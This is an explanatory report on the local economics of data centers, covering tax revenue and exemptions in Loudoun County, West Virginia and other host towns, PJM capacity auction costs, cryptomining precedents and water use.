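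Microsoft points out that Quincy's poverty rate fell from 29.4 percent in 2012 to 13.1 percent in 2023. The company has an interest in the claim, but the later figure matches the census estimate in CensusDepth's *Quincy city, Washington*. Starting in 2012 makes the improvement look larger because that year followed a deep recession. Between 2012 and 2023, the number of poor people also fell by 21 percent in Klickitat County and 17 percent in Wasco. Quincy's drop was much steeper, though estimates for a town this small have wide margins of error, and some poor families may have left as housing costs rose.

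Jobs could explain part of it. KUOW reports that a single data center in Quincy needs 50 workers or fewer, but the town has enough data centers to make the industry a substantial employer. Microsoft employs about 400 people in central Washington, not counting 200 security contractors. The school superintendent, Nik Bergman, told the Tulsa Flyer that graduates can go straight into data center jobs that support a family.

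The sharpest arguments about Quincy have taken place elsewhere in the state. The Seattle Times and ProPublica found that the sales tax exemption, which legislators passed to bring jobs to places like Quincy, can now go to data centers in downtown Seattle, and that the state had never properly checked whether it was worth the cost. People in the region worry more about the strain on the power grid.

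### Prineville, Oregon

Crook County, where Prineville is located, once had five major lumber mills and led the nation in ponderosa pine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How the digital revolution gave a second life*. Overlogging wrecked the industry, and the 2008 recession hurt what remained. Area Development's *It's Prineville, Oregon, for Facebook Data Center* (2011) reported that the county's unemployment rate was 17.4 percent, the highest in Oregon, when Facebook was building its first data center and promising 35 jobs. Apple followed, and the two companies had created about 300 permanent jobs by the time OPB reported on the town's housing shortage. Local officials have since put the number above 500. Prineville's population grew from about 9,000 in 2010 to nearly 11,000 in 2020.

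Crook County can be compared with its neighbors. The table uses Grimoldby's figures for the Columbia Gorge and central Oregon. *Per Capita Personal Income in Central Oregon* (Grimoldby, 2024) is the source for the central Oregon figures.

| County | Main town | Income per head, 2022 | Yearly growth, 2001–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasco (host) | The Dalles | $52,093 | 3.7% |
| Hood River | Hood River | $64,748 | 4.9% |
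| Crook (host) | Prineville | $51,931 | 4.3% |
| Jefferson | Madras | $43,354 | 3.5% |
| Deschutes | Bend | $71,627 | 4.5% |
| Oregon | | $62,303 | 3.8% |

Crook grew faster than Jefferson and was about 18 percent further ahead after 21 years. But about half of that period came before the data centers, and Bend, a fast-growing city within commuting distance, may also have helped Crook grow.

*Per Capita Personal Income in Oregon's Counties* (Hendrickson, 2026) ranks Crook 11th of the state's 36 counties in 2024 and Wasco 21st. Crook's residents earned slightly less per head from work than Wasco's ($31,558 against $31,943), but their total income was higher because they received more from investments, rent and government benefits such as Social Security. That looks more like an influx of retirees than an effect of data centers. Morrow County, where Amazon has a large cluster of data centers,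 ranks 33rd.

Crook County's economic output rose 25 percent between 2021 and 2022, before adjusting for inflation, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, but income per person rose only 0.1 percent. The end of pandemic aid held incomes down across Oregon that year, but they still grew 1.1 percent statewide. O'Leary found the same kind of gap between output and income in the gas counties of Appalachia.

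The dispute in Prineville is over the terms of the next deal. Tax exemptions for data centers were worth more than $130 million in one recent year, according to Bend Source. If the sites employ 500 people, that is $260,000 per job that year, although the county could not have collected the full amount if the companies had gone elsewhere. In a 2026 presentation, *Economic Development Possibilities and Concerns for Oregon's Rural Communities*, city manager Steve Forrester lists nearly $2.3 million in contributions to schools and an estimated $25 million in infrastructure, mostly for water. Facebook's first exemption is about to expire, and Forrester expects the city's property tax revenue to roughly double.

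### A bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas

Rockdale depended on an Alcoa aluminum smelter for half a century. Alcoa stopped production in 2008, and about a decade later bitcoin mining companies, which run computers around the clock to earn the digital currency, arrived to use the power connections. Bitmain, a Chinese firm, announced a large site in 2018 and cut it back within months, after the price of bitcoin fell. Another company, Riot, now runs one of the country's largest bitcoin mines on the old smelter property.

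Bitcoin mining resembles coal mining more than Google's business does, because a bitcoin miner's income rises and falls with the price of one commodity. Rockdale also resembles The Dalles in 2000. During a heat wave in August 2023, Riot earned more from cutting its power use than from mining bitcoin. A company that can make money by shutting down its machines is an unreliable employer, even if the shutdowns help the grid.

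### Gui'an, China

The Chinese government made Gui'an, in the poor southwestern province of Guizhou, a national development zone in 2014 and steered data centers there, including Huawei's largest. Much of the evidence on how residents have fared is secondhand. *The Barren Mountain Got a Data Centre*, an AI-assisted essay by the blogger rawveg, relays reporting by the news agency AFP from July 2026. A shopkeeper told AFP that roads and trade had improved, and another resident said villagers no longer had to leave to find work.

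AFP also quoted researchers at DSET, a Taiwanese institute that is not a neutral judge of Beijing's planning. Guizhou's output grew 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was second to last in the country. The province also has one of China's heaviest debt burdens. DSET concluded that data centers bring heavy investment in land and equipment but do little for local incomes.

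The term "enclave" fits the wages and imported equipment better than the financing. In Levin's account of Peru, foreign firms paid for the guano trade, while Guizhou borrowed to build the roads and power lines that the data centers use, and it will still owe the money if the companies leave. However, Guizhou has more than 38 million people and has also borrowed for highways and bridges unrelated to computing, so these province-wide figures can't isolate the effect of Gui'an.

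### How the seven predictions fare

The idea that data centers have weak linkages to the local economy has the most support. Cascade Business News reported Facebook's estimate that every full-time job at one of its data centers created five elsewhere, along with a fall in Crook County's unemployment from 17 to 6.5 percent. But the estimate is several times the multiplier for coal, and unemployment fell nationwide in those years. Quincy is a partial exception because its cluster of data centers is big enough to provide steady work for a small town.

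The three older towns have not had a construction slump yet, mainly because building never stopped. In Quincy, sales tax revenue jumped from about $800,000 in 2006 to more than $4 million in 2007 and 2008, while three data centers were going up, and the mayor then expected it to fall, according to The Daily Herald's *Data fuels Quincy's boom*. In Prineville, many of the construction jobs have lasted more than a decade. Workers who stay that long have settled in, so the slump could be worse when it comes.

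Farming remains the most common work in Quincy, which is evidence against data centers crowding out other industries by raising wages. Prineville had problems with housing and electricity, which employers and residents share. Rents rose, though Bend's growth was also pushing up rents in the area. OPB reported an electricity shortfall that threatened to keep new employers away.

These towns are only now taking on the risk of depending on data center taxes for their budgets. Google's tax bill fell 28 percent in two years, which shows how fast the revenue can shrink between rounds of investment. Fortune estimated that Google could be paying as much as a third of The Dalles' $90 million budget once its other exemptions end in the 2030s. In Quincy, data centers lowered residents' share of the cost of the high school and the hospital, but that share would go back up if the data centers lost value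 before the bonds were paid off.

Outside owners closed the smelter in The Dalles, but Google, also an outside owner, has so far kept its data centers there running. It is removing worn equipment from its 2006 campus and putting up a new building there, without asking for new tax breaks, according to Columbia Community Connection's *Google says new 77,000-square-foot data center will receive no new tax incentives*. This is the best available evidence on whether an owner will reinvest when the first machines wear out, but it may not hold elsewhere, because Google is one of the richest companies in the world and is reinvesting at a site with cheap power during a boom.

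Google does not control workers in The Dalles as company-town histories would lead one to expect, because it employs too few people to dictate wages. One resident told Fortune that the city was becoming "a stealth company town", but the complaint was about secrecy. Google did influence the city government, which fought a newspaper on the company's behalf.

Host towns started with less bargaining power than the companies, but the gap has narrowed. Apple put its expansion in Prineville on hold until Oregon passed a tax bill in 2015, according to OPB, and the mayor said of the data centers that "they don't have to be here". The Dalles gave Google a 15-year exemption when the town was desperate. By 2021 it could get about half of the normal tax on one new building and 60 percent on the next. This is the shift toward the host that Vernon predicted, but the city had leverage because Google wanted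 to build more. Quincy, by contrast, got full property tax from the beginning, when it had no data centers, because the companies wanted its cheap power.

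## Tax revenue, tax breaks and dependence in public budgets

Quincy taxed its data centers in full from the beginning, as did Loudoun County, Virginia, which now has about 200 of them. Loudoun expects $1.3 billion in tax from data centers this fiscal year (Sowers, 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). Its budget is the best place to test the prediction that local governments come to depend on this revenue, because the county has collected it for long enough for dependence to develop.

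### How a county taxes a data center

Virginia counties tax two kinds of property in a data center. Real property is the land, the building and anything permanently attached to them, such as generators, chillers and cooling towers, as the Compute Law Blog explains. Personal property is mostly the computers. Assessors value those at a percentage of what the owner paid, including shipping and installation, and the percentage drops each year. Loudoun taxes real property at $0.805 per $100 of value and data center equipment at $4.15, according to the Blue Ridge Leader.

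Equipment brings in about two-thirds of Loudoun's data center tax revenue. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, gives the county's expected revenue for fiscal 2027 as $879 million from equipment and $417 million from buildings. The equipment share is large because servers are expensive and taxed at five times the rate on buildings. Equipment revenue is also unstable, because a server loses most of its taxable value within four years.

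The tax on a batch of servers in any year is

tax = original cost × percentage for the servers' age × tax rate

Suppose a company installs $1 billion of servers in a county with a 4 percent property tax rate, and the county values them at 50, 40, 30, 20 and then 10 percent of cost in successive years. The tax is $1 billion × 50% × 4% = $20 million in the first year and $4 million in the fifth. Loudoun County, Virginia, used these percentages until 2026. It now uses 60, 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent, then 5 percent for older equipment, according to DMA's *Virginia Loudoun County Property Tax Updates*. The county's chief tax assessor, Robert Wertz, changed the schedule after consultants compared it with market values and with other Virginia localities, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*.

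| Year | 4% rate, old percentages | Loudoun's rate and 2026 percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.0 million | $24.9 million |
| 2 | $16.0 million | $18.7 million |
| 3 | $12.0 million | $12.5 million |
| 4 | $8.0 million | $6.2 million |
| 5 | $4.0 million | $4.2 million |
| 6, if the owner buys new servers | $20.0 million | $24.9 million |
| 6, if the owner keeps the old ones | $4.0 million at most | $2.1 million |

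Over ten years in Loudoun County, a data center owner pays about $133 million in tax if it replaces its servers once and about $77 million if it never does. The county has no say in that decision.

Tax revenue also depends on how often owners replace the machines. With a constant $1 billion of servers in place and purchases spread evenly, Loudoun would collect an average of $18.7 million a year if owners replaced them every three years, $13.3 million if every five and $11.4 million if every six. Short hardware lives, which worry investors, therefore raise the county's revenue. Prince William County (2026), Loudoun's neighbor, reports that its data centers are keeping equipment longer and that this makes its tax base more predictable. That is probably true, but keeping equipment longer also shrinks the tax base unless companies keep adding machines.

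Tax revenue is steadier when server purchases are spread out over time. Loudoun's 200 data centers vary in age, so revenue from new servers in one building offsets the decline from old servers in another. A rural county with a single campus that installs all its servers at once would see the full drop in the table, from $24.9 million to $4.2 million in four years.

### Loudoun's growing reliance

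Data centers supplied 14 percent of Loudoun's general fund revenue in fiscal 2017 and 33 percent in fiscal 2024, according to the *Finance Work Group Report on County Budget* (2023) from the Loudoun Coalition, a citizens' group that wants the county to spend less of the money. In early 2025 the county administrator, Tim Hemstreet, put the share at 38 percent, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The figure for fiscal 2027 is 45 percent, but that is a share of local taxes alone, so part of the increase from 38 percent comes from the change in definition.

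Homeowners have had much of the benefit. The county's real property tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 of assessed value in fiscal 2012 to $0.805 in fiscal 2026, according to *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*, a presentation by the county's economic development chief (Rizer, 2025). Rizer calculates that this saves the average homeowner $3,531 a year. That overstates the saving, because home values have risen since 2012 and a lower rate would now raise the same money. The average bill on an existing home was $6,280 in 2025, only $57 less than the year before, and the county expected it to rise by $141 in 2026.

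Data centers cost the county little relative to the tax they pay. City Journal reports a county estimate that they require about 4 cents of public services per dollar of tax, against 25 cents for typical commercial property. They add almost no children to local schools. On these figures, few other land uses cost so little per dollar of tax, and coal camps, which housed miners' families, certainly cost more.

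The extra money has also paid for a larger government. Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026) shows spending by county departments growing by an average of 10 percent a year from fiscal 2023 to 2027, up from 8 percent in the five years before. The fiscal 2027 budget adds 234 staff positions, and data centers supply 69 percent of the increase in local taxes. Salaries are the hardest spending to cut if revenue falls. The county has been more careful with construction, paying cash for schools and roads it would otherwise have borrowed for. That lets it delay a road project for a year if revenue falls, which it couldn't do with a debt payment.

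### Wrong forecasts in both directions

Loudoun has often misjudged the revenue. In fiscal 2018 it budgeted for $154.9 million in tax on business computer equipment and collected $195.2 million, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend*. A few years later it overestimated the revenue because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to power grid problems, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. Caleb Weitz, a county finance official, blamed the pandemic and changes in the industry, as quoted in Bacon's Rebellion's *Loudoun’s Golden Goose Lays Fewer Eggs*. The county then estimated more cautiously and ended fiscal 2024 with a surplus of $259 million and fiscal 2025 with a surplus of $194 million, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *BOS assigns $194M FY25 budget surplus to one-time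 priorities*.

The county has limited its reliance on data center taxes in response to these misses. It may spend surpluses only on one-time needs. Since 2023, supervisors have kept a reserve with a target of 10 percent of a year's data center taxes. They have also set targets for slower spending growth.

Revenue growth now depends on politics as much as on the industry. Supervisors ended automatic approval of data centers in March 2025, though projects already under way can still go ahead. In July 2026 they told staff to prepare a pause on new applications, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). After such a pause, elected officials would have to raise other revenue or cut spending as the existing buildings age, budget director Megan Bourke says in Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead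 end* (2026).

### If the buying stopped

Loudoun's depreciation schedule can be used to estimate the worst case, in which every operator keeps its current machines and buys nothing new. If all the equipment were brand new, its taxable value would fall from 60 to 45 percent of cost in the first year, a drop of a quarter. If the equipment were spread evenly over five ages, the drop would be about a third. Loudoun's mix is somewhere in between, so the county would lose roughly $220 million to $300 million of its $879 million in equipment tax in the first year, and half or more of the $879 million by the second.

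The county's reserve was due to reach about $128 million in fiscal 2026, which would cover about half of the first year's loss. Wertz told Marketplace that the reserve is meant to offset "blips" from a mistaken estimate, and it is large enough for that.

Loudoun could also raise taxes. Each cent on the real property rate brought in about $17.3 million in fiscal 2026, so replacing the first year's loss would take 13 to 17 cents and cost the average homeowner roughly $1,000 to $1,350 a year. The rate would still be far below its 2012 level. Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired science teacher, told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year if that would stop the data centers. Many of her neighbors would presumably disagree, but a rich county could afford that much.

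A total halt is very unlikely while demand for computing is growing. A more plausible outcome is that operators replace old machines but add few more. Revenue would then level off, and a government whose departments have been growing by 10 percent a year would have to adjust to budgets that barely grow.

### Alaska's oil money

Alaska shows what happens to a budget that depends on one commodity when the price collapses. The state repealed its personal income tax in 1980, soon after its oil pipeline opened, and has no statewide sales tax. In fiscal 2012, when its oil sold for more than $110 a barrel, legislators had about $9.5 billion in revenue they could spend freely, roughly nine-tenths of it from oil. By fiscal 2016 the price was about $43 and that revenue was about $1.5 billion. Alaska's main tax on oil is a *severance tax*, meaning a tax on a resource when a company takes it out of the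 ground. It brought in around $6 billion in fiscal 2012 and less than $200 million in fiscal 2016. That drop was much steeper than the fall in price because Alaska taxes producers' profits, which low prices nearly wiped out.

Like Alaska, Loudoun used a windfall to lower what residents pay. City Journal compares Loudoun with Norway because the county saves some of its data center money. But Norway saves nearly all of the state's oil income, while Loudoun spends most of what it collects.

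Loudoun's tax revenue would respond more slowly to a price crash than Alaska's. A fall in the oil price cuts the revenue from every barrel at once, and Alaska's unrestricted revenue dropped by more than half in fiscal 2015 alone. Loudoun taxes the original cost of servers, so a crash in the price of computing would not change the bill on those already in place. The county would lose the money over several years, on a schedule it can predict. Loudoun's supervisors can also raise the substantial tax that homeowners still pay, while Alaska would have had to bring back a tax that most residents had never paid.

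The comparison is limited because Loudoun has never been through a bust. Its worst experience so far is a forecast that was too high during a boom.

Prince William County shows how much power a host can gain once the buildings are up, as Vernon's obsolescing bargain predicts. The county raised its tax rate on computer equipment from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100, and its total data center revenue rose 77 percent to $293.7 million, according to Prince William County's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). Computer equipment brought in $123.9 million, compared with about $72 million at the old rate, so the higher rate accounts for roughly two-fifths of the year's increase. Companies kept building, and the county expects $549.7 million in data center revenue in fiscal 2027, about 28 percent of its general fund tax revenue, Potomac Local (2026) reports. This growth also makes the county more dependent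 on data centers.

### The sales tax that states give up

Loudoun County gains revenue from data centers, but the state gives some up. Virginia waives sales tax on the computers and other equipment that qualifying data centers buy, including replacements. To qualify, a company must invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 well-paid jobs, according to *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026). The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* puts the cost of the exemption at roughly $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, up from nearly $1 billion two years earlier.

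The sales tax rate in Northern Virginia is 6 percent, so the state's exemption saves a company about $60 million when it buys $1 billion of servers there. Loudoun County then collects about $66 million in property tax on those servers over five years. Most of the exempted sales tax would have gone to the state, but all of the property tax goes to the county. Residents of Southwest Virginia therefore help pay for the exemption but don't benefit from the schools that Loudoun's property tax helps fund.

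This is why official estimates of the exemption's return differ so much. JLARC's 2024 study estimated that the state recovered about 48 cents for each dollar it gave up. The state's economic development agency, in a 2026 report quoted by the Compute Law Blog, estimated that state and local governments together received $1.70 for each dollar. Both estimates can be right, since the higher one includes local taxes.

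Either figure depends on the *but-for question*: how much of the investment would have come without the tax break? If the $1.70 counts all the tax that the data centers paid, and s is the share of the investment that came only because of the exemption, then

net gain per dollar exempted = 1.70 × s − (1 − s)

A sales tax exemption brings in tax from data centers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but it gives up the sales tax that the state would have collected from those that would have come anyway. The exemption breaks even when about 37 percent of the exempted data centers would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If that share is 90 percent, the public gains $1.43 per dollar of sales tax exempted, and if it is 20 percent, the public loses 46 cents. These figures leave out the cost of public services and any effect on electricity bills.

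In 2019 JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditor, estimated that 90 percent of data center investment receiving the state's sales tax exemption would not have come without it, according to SDI Alliance's *Loudon Tax Incentives*. Virginia created the exemption in 2010 after losing a project to North Carolina, which gives some support to a high figure. But the estimate predates the AI boom, and Northern Virginia's fiber and existing cluster are now strong attractions too. Companies also have a strong incentive to tell auditors that the tax break was decisive. Quincy's history is consistent with a middle figure, since companies came for cheap power but Washington legislators still felt they had to add a sales tax break.

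The answer also depends on whether one state drops its exemption or all of them do. The watchdog group Good Jobs First counted 36 states with tax breaks specifically for data centers (Scott, 2026, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*). If one state dropped its exemption, it might lose most new projects. If all 36 did so together, companies would still need roughly as many data centers, and the states would collect the tax. So s is high for any one state partly because the other 35 offer tax breaks.

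Bahar and Wright's work suggests that tax breaks matter least in the counties that gain jobs. They found that incentives came to about 2 percent of investment in counties with hyperscale data centers and 62 percent in counties with colocation sites. A 2 percent discount is unlikely to draw a company to a county it would otherwise have rejected, though it could settle a choice between two similar ones. A project may well depend on a 62 percent subsidy, but colocation counties saw no gain in information-sector jobs. Part of the gap may come from how the sums are counted, since tenants rather than the owner buy the computers in a colocation site.

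City Journal argues that the exemption brings the sales tax closer to its purpose, which is to tax final consumption rather than purchases between businesses. This argument doesn't depend on whether data centers would have come without the exemption. It is a fair defense of exempting all business equipment, but a weaker one for exempting data centers while still taxing a restaurant's ovens.

Most states make this hard to check. Only 11 of the 36 states with these tax breaks disclose which companies benefit, and at least 14 states don't publish how much revenue they lose. Illinois had approved 27 projects by 2024, up from six in 2020, but stopped publishing an annual figure for lost revenue in fiscal 2023, Hong reports. Missing information also helped coal owners in Kentucky escape taxes, when two-thirds of them ignored the state's forms, but state governments have the figures for data centers.

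Virginia legislators compromised in 2026. They kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centers use, which they expect to raise up to $600 million a year, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. Unlike revenue from the property tax on servers, revenue from this tax doesn't shrink as the machines age.

### West Virginia's 2025 law

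West Virginia took both the siting decision and much of the tax away from its counties. House Bill 2014, which Governor Patrick Morrisey signed in April 2025, creates a category of certified "high impact" data centers and exempts them from county and city zoning, noise, lighting and other land-use rules. The exemption also covers the districts that the law allows for power plants serving them.

The law also redirects part of the property tax. West Virginia's counties and school boards levy a regular tax that officials set each year, and voters can approve an extra one, called an excess levy. The law leaves the excess levies alone. It splits the regular tax on a data center's added value five ways:

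| Recipient | Share |
|---|---|
| State fund for cutting the personal income tax | 50% |
| County commission where the data center stands | 30% |
| All 55 county commissions, by population | 10% |
| State grants for economic development | 5% |
| State fund for stabilizing the electric grid | 5% |

*Tax Impact of Data Centers on Local Communities* (Muchow, 2026), written for the State Treasurer, estimates the tax revenue from two projects. The larger is a $10 billion data center that Penzance Management plans in Berkeley County, with $4 billion of buildings and $6 billion of servers. If the assessor accepts those costs, the data center would pay $62.4 million a year in tax. Schools would get $28.3 million of that from the excess levy. The other $34.1 million is regular tax, of which the county commission would get $10.5 million, including its small share of the statewide money. Muchow calculates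 that school revenue would rise by about a quarter and the commission's by a third.

Muchow assumes that the second project, Google's in Putnam County, will cost $7 billion. It would pay $40.9 million a year, of which local governments would keep $25.7 million. The local share is about 62 or 63 percent in both counties.

Those gains are large compared with having no data center, but smaller compared with ordinary law, which gives rural counties and schools, on average, more than 99 percent of the regular levy. At that average share, Berkeley's commission would have received $13.8 million instead of $10.5 million, and its schools would have received $20 million more. The schools' real loss is probably much less, because the state counts most of the regular levy against the aid it sends each district and so replaces much of the tax it takes with aid.

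West Virginia values qualifying high-technology equipment at 5 percent of its cost from the first year, so $6 billion of servers would bring in only $4.4 million in tax. The table applies each place's rules to the Penzance project, with the building's value held constant.

| Tax per year | Berkeley County | Loudoun's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, $4 billion | $58.1 million | $32.2 million |
| Servers, $6 billion, first year | $4.4 million | $149.4 million |
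| Servers, fifth year | $4.4 million | $24.9 million |
| Total, first year | $62.4 million | $181.6 million |
| Total, fifth year | $62.4 million | $57.1 million |

Loudoun would collect an average of about $112 million a year over five years, nearly twice as much, and would keep all of it. Ohio and Pennsylvania would collect nothing on the servers because they exempt this kind of property. Competition with such states is the usual reason given for West Virginia's low valuation.

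Berkeley's revenue would be much steadier than Loudoun's because 93 percent of it would come from buildings, so the owner's decisions about replacing servers would hardly affect it. West Virginia has given up most of the tax on servers, which would have been the larger but less stable source of revenue. Revenue could still fall if the site closes or its assessed value drops. Muchow expects assessors to consider income as well as cost, in which case a half-empty data center could pay much less tax.

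Half of the regular levy will go toward lower income taxes, which is close to what Alaska did in 1980. The $17 million a year from the Penzance project is less than 1 percent of what West Virginia collects in income tax, so losing it would barely affect the state's budget. The budget would be more exposed if the state attracted dozens of such projects and cut the income tax to match.

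## Who pays for power and water

The tax on a data center goes to one county or state, but its electricity comes from a grid that serves many counties, whose residents have been paying for it for decades. The data center mainly uses capacity on that grid and, in some towns, water. Any losses to other people come mainly through higher bills.

### How a bill is built

An electricity bill has four main parts. Energy is the cost of generating the power people use. Capacity is a payment to power plants for being available when demand peaks, even if they rarely run. Transmission pays for the high-voltage lines, and distribution pays for local poles and wires.

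PJM runs the grid and the wholesale power market for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. In the first half of 2026, energy made up 63.5 percent of the wholesale cost of power there, transmission 17.4 percent and capacity 17.1 percent, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that checks PJM's markets. Retail bills also include distribution costs.

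A large new user can raise other people's bills. If nobody can build power plants fast enough to meet the added demand, buyers compete for the existing supply and everyone pays the higher price.

A data center that closes can leave behind equipment that a utility built for it. Suppose a utility spends $120 million on a substation and lines for one data center and plans to recover the money evenly over 30 years. If the data center closes after ten, $80 million is still unpaid. Spread over 200,000 other customers, that is $400 each, before interest.

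### The PJM auctions

PJM buys capacity in auctions, normally three years ahead. It forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts power plants' offers from the cheapest upward until it has enough. Every accepted plant in an area gets the same price, so a small shortage can raise the cost of the whole supply.

In the July 2024 auction, the price for most of the region rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt per day, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. The monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to data centers, RTO Insider reports. The table shows what has happened since. The prices come from *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator. The amounts for 2026 are the monitor's four-auction totals minus the amounts for the other auctions.

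| Year beginning June | Price per megawatt per day | Total cost | Monitor's estimate of the part due to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

The data center share fell even though data center demand in PJM's forecasts nearly tripled, from 7,927 to 21,470 megawatts. The likely reason is a price cap that PJM agreed on with state governors and has applied since the auction for 2026. PJM estimated that the price in that auction would have been nearly $389 without the cap, according to Utility Dive. A cap limits how much extra demand can raise the price, but it doesn't add power plants. The latest auction, in July 2026, ended 6,831 megawatts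 short of what PJM needs to meet its reliability standard.

Most of this money goes to the owners of power plants that already existed. The July auction secured 138,318 megawatts, of which only 525 came from new plants and upgrades to old ones (PJM, 2026). The owner of a plant that would have stayed open at the 2024 price now collects economic rent, like a landowner above a rich coal seam. Data center companies don't receive that rent, and they also pay the higher price.

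For that reason, the $6.3 billion in the last row overstates the cost to everyone else. Data centers make up roughly an eighth of forecast peak demand. If PJM's customers share costs in proportion to peak demand, data centers would pay about $2 billion of the $16.4 billion, and other customers would pay about $4.2 billion more than without data centers. If the new data centers are never built, other customers will bear nearly all of the $6.3 billion. PJM adds that the auction total is not the final cost to customers, because some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from the auction price.

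There is a real risk of paying for data centers that are never built. In the auction for 2027, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion was for data centers that did not yet exist, Utility Dive reports. Announcements are a poor guide to what companies will build. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026) calculate in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* that the data centers announced for 2030 or earlier would use 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in that year, more than three times the 606 that the consulting firm McKinsey projects.

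Utilities have already begun cutting their forecasts. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts to cover its shortage, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think the purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts (Howland, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026). Consumer advocates from Maryland and four other states have asked federal regulators to postpone the next auction, planned for December 9, so that customers don't pay billions for speculative demand. PJM wants to go ahead, citing the price cap and the disruption a delay would cause (Focal News, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*, 2026).

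Some analysts blame PJM's planning rather than the data centers. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that errors in PJM's planning model cost its residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They argue that if PJM buys more capacity than it needs, a shortage starts sooner, and each new data center then raises the price by more. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the AI industry. Lahvis and colleagues call data centers the primary driver of the shortage, but they also blame slow permits, scarce equipment and investors' doubts about future demand.

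Capacity charges are also only part of the recent rise in costs. The wholesale cost of power rose from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 a year later, and energy accounted for $23.47 of the $38.34 increase. Monitoring Analytics estimates that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to capacity charges, so their effect on those charges accounts for at most 29 percent of the increase. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $111 of that added cost annually if its supplier passed on the full amount. The estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on energy and transmission prices.

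### When a new customer lowers bills

A new customer can also reduce everyone else's share of a utility's fixed costs:

fixed cost per kilowatt-hour = yearly fixed costs / kilowatt-hours sold

If a utility has $500 million in annual fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, its fixed cost is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data center buys another 2 billion and the utility needs no new equipment, the fixed cost falls to 4.2 cents. If serving the data center adds $150 million a year in equipment costs, the fixed cost rises to 5.4 cents. The break-even point is $100 million a year, which is what the data center would pay at the original 5 cents.

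Watten and colleagues found that data centers slightly lowered state electricity rates up to 2024. A 2025 study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states with more growth in demand tended to have smaller price increases. In North Dakota, for example, demand grew by nearly 40 percent between 2019 and 2024, and the average price fell after adjusting for inflation. Both findings fit the case where a grid has spare capacity, which PJM no longer has.

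In *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, Ma (2026) estimated that new power plant capacity jumped by about 1,620 megawatts roughly three years after a county's first data center. The margin of error runs from a loss of 282 megawatts to a gain of 3,522, so the effect could be zero. Counties are also an awkward unit for measuring this, since a data center can draw power from a plant several counties away.

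### The cryptocurrency precedent

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for data centers crowding out other users by raising power prices, because miners also use a great deal of electricity and employ few people. Plattsburgh, in upstate New York, had a fixed allotment of cheap hydropower. In the winter of 2017–18, miners helped push the city over that allotment, and it had to buy the extra power at market prices. Residents' bills went up, and in March 2018 the city stopped accepting new miners for 18 months.

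Matteo Benetton, Giovanni Compiani and Adair Morse studied cryptomining across upstate New York in *When Cryptomining Comes to Town* (2023). They isolated the miners' effect by using changes in the price of bitcoin, which make mining more or less profitable for reasons unrelated to the region. They estimated that mining added $92 million a year to small businesses' electricity bills and $204 million to households'. Local governments collected more business tax, but this offset only a small part of the increase. The dollar figures depend on a model of what bills would have been without the miners, so they are less certain than a simple comparison of bills.

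The Chinese government fixed electricity prices, so miners couldn't bid them up. Benetton and colleagues found lower wages and less investment in cities where miners had arrived, which they attribute to electricity rationing, since a factory that can't get power suffers even if its price stays the same. In both countries, the miners did damage without hiring workers away from other employers, so studies of local wages in booming industries would have missed the cause.

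AI data centers may strain a grid more than bitcoin miners of the same size. Miners can switch off when power is scarce, as Riot did profitably in Texas, but a company running an AI service loses customers if it shuts down.

### Water withdrawn and water used up

Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. *Withdrawal* is all the water a site takes in, and *consumption* is the part that is lost, mostly to evaporation. The rest drains to a treatment plant. City meters record withdrawal, so they overstate what the river or aquifer loses, though withdrawal is the right measure for sizing the city's pipes and pumps.

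Google used 434 million gallons of water in The Dalles in 2024, a third of the city's supply. Microsoft's data centers in West Des Moines, Iowa, used about 11.5 million gallons in July 2022, or 6 percent of the district's water that month, according to West Des Moines Water Works records that the Associated Press reported in 2023. Google's average daily use over the year was about three times Microsoft's in that hot month, but much of the difference in share comes from the different sizes of the two water systems.

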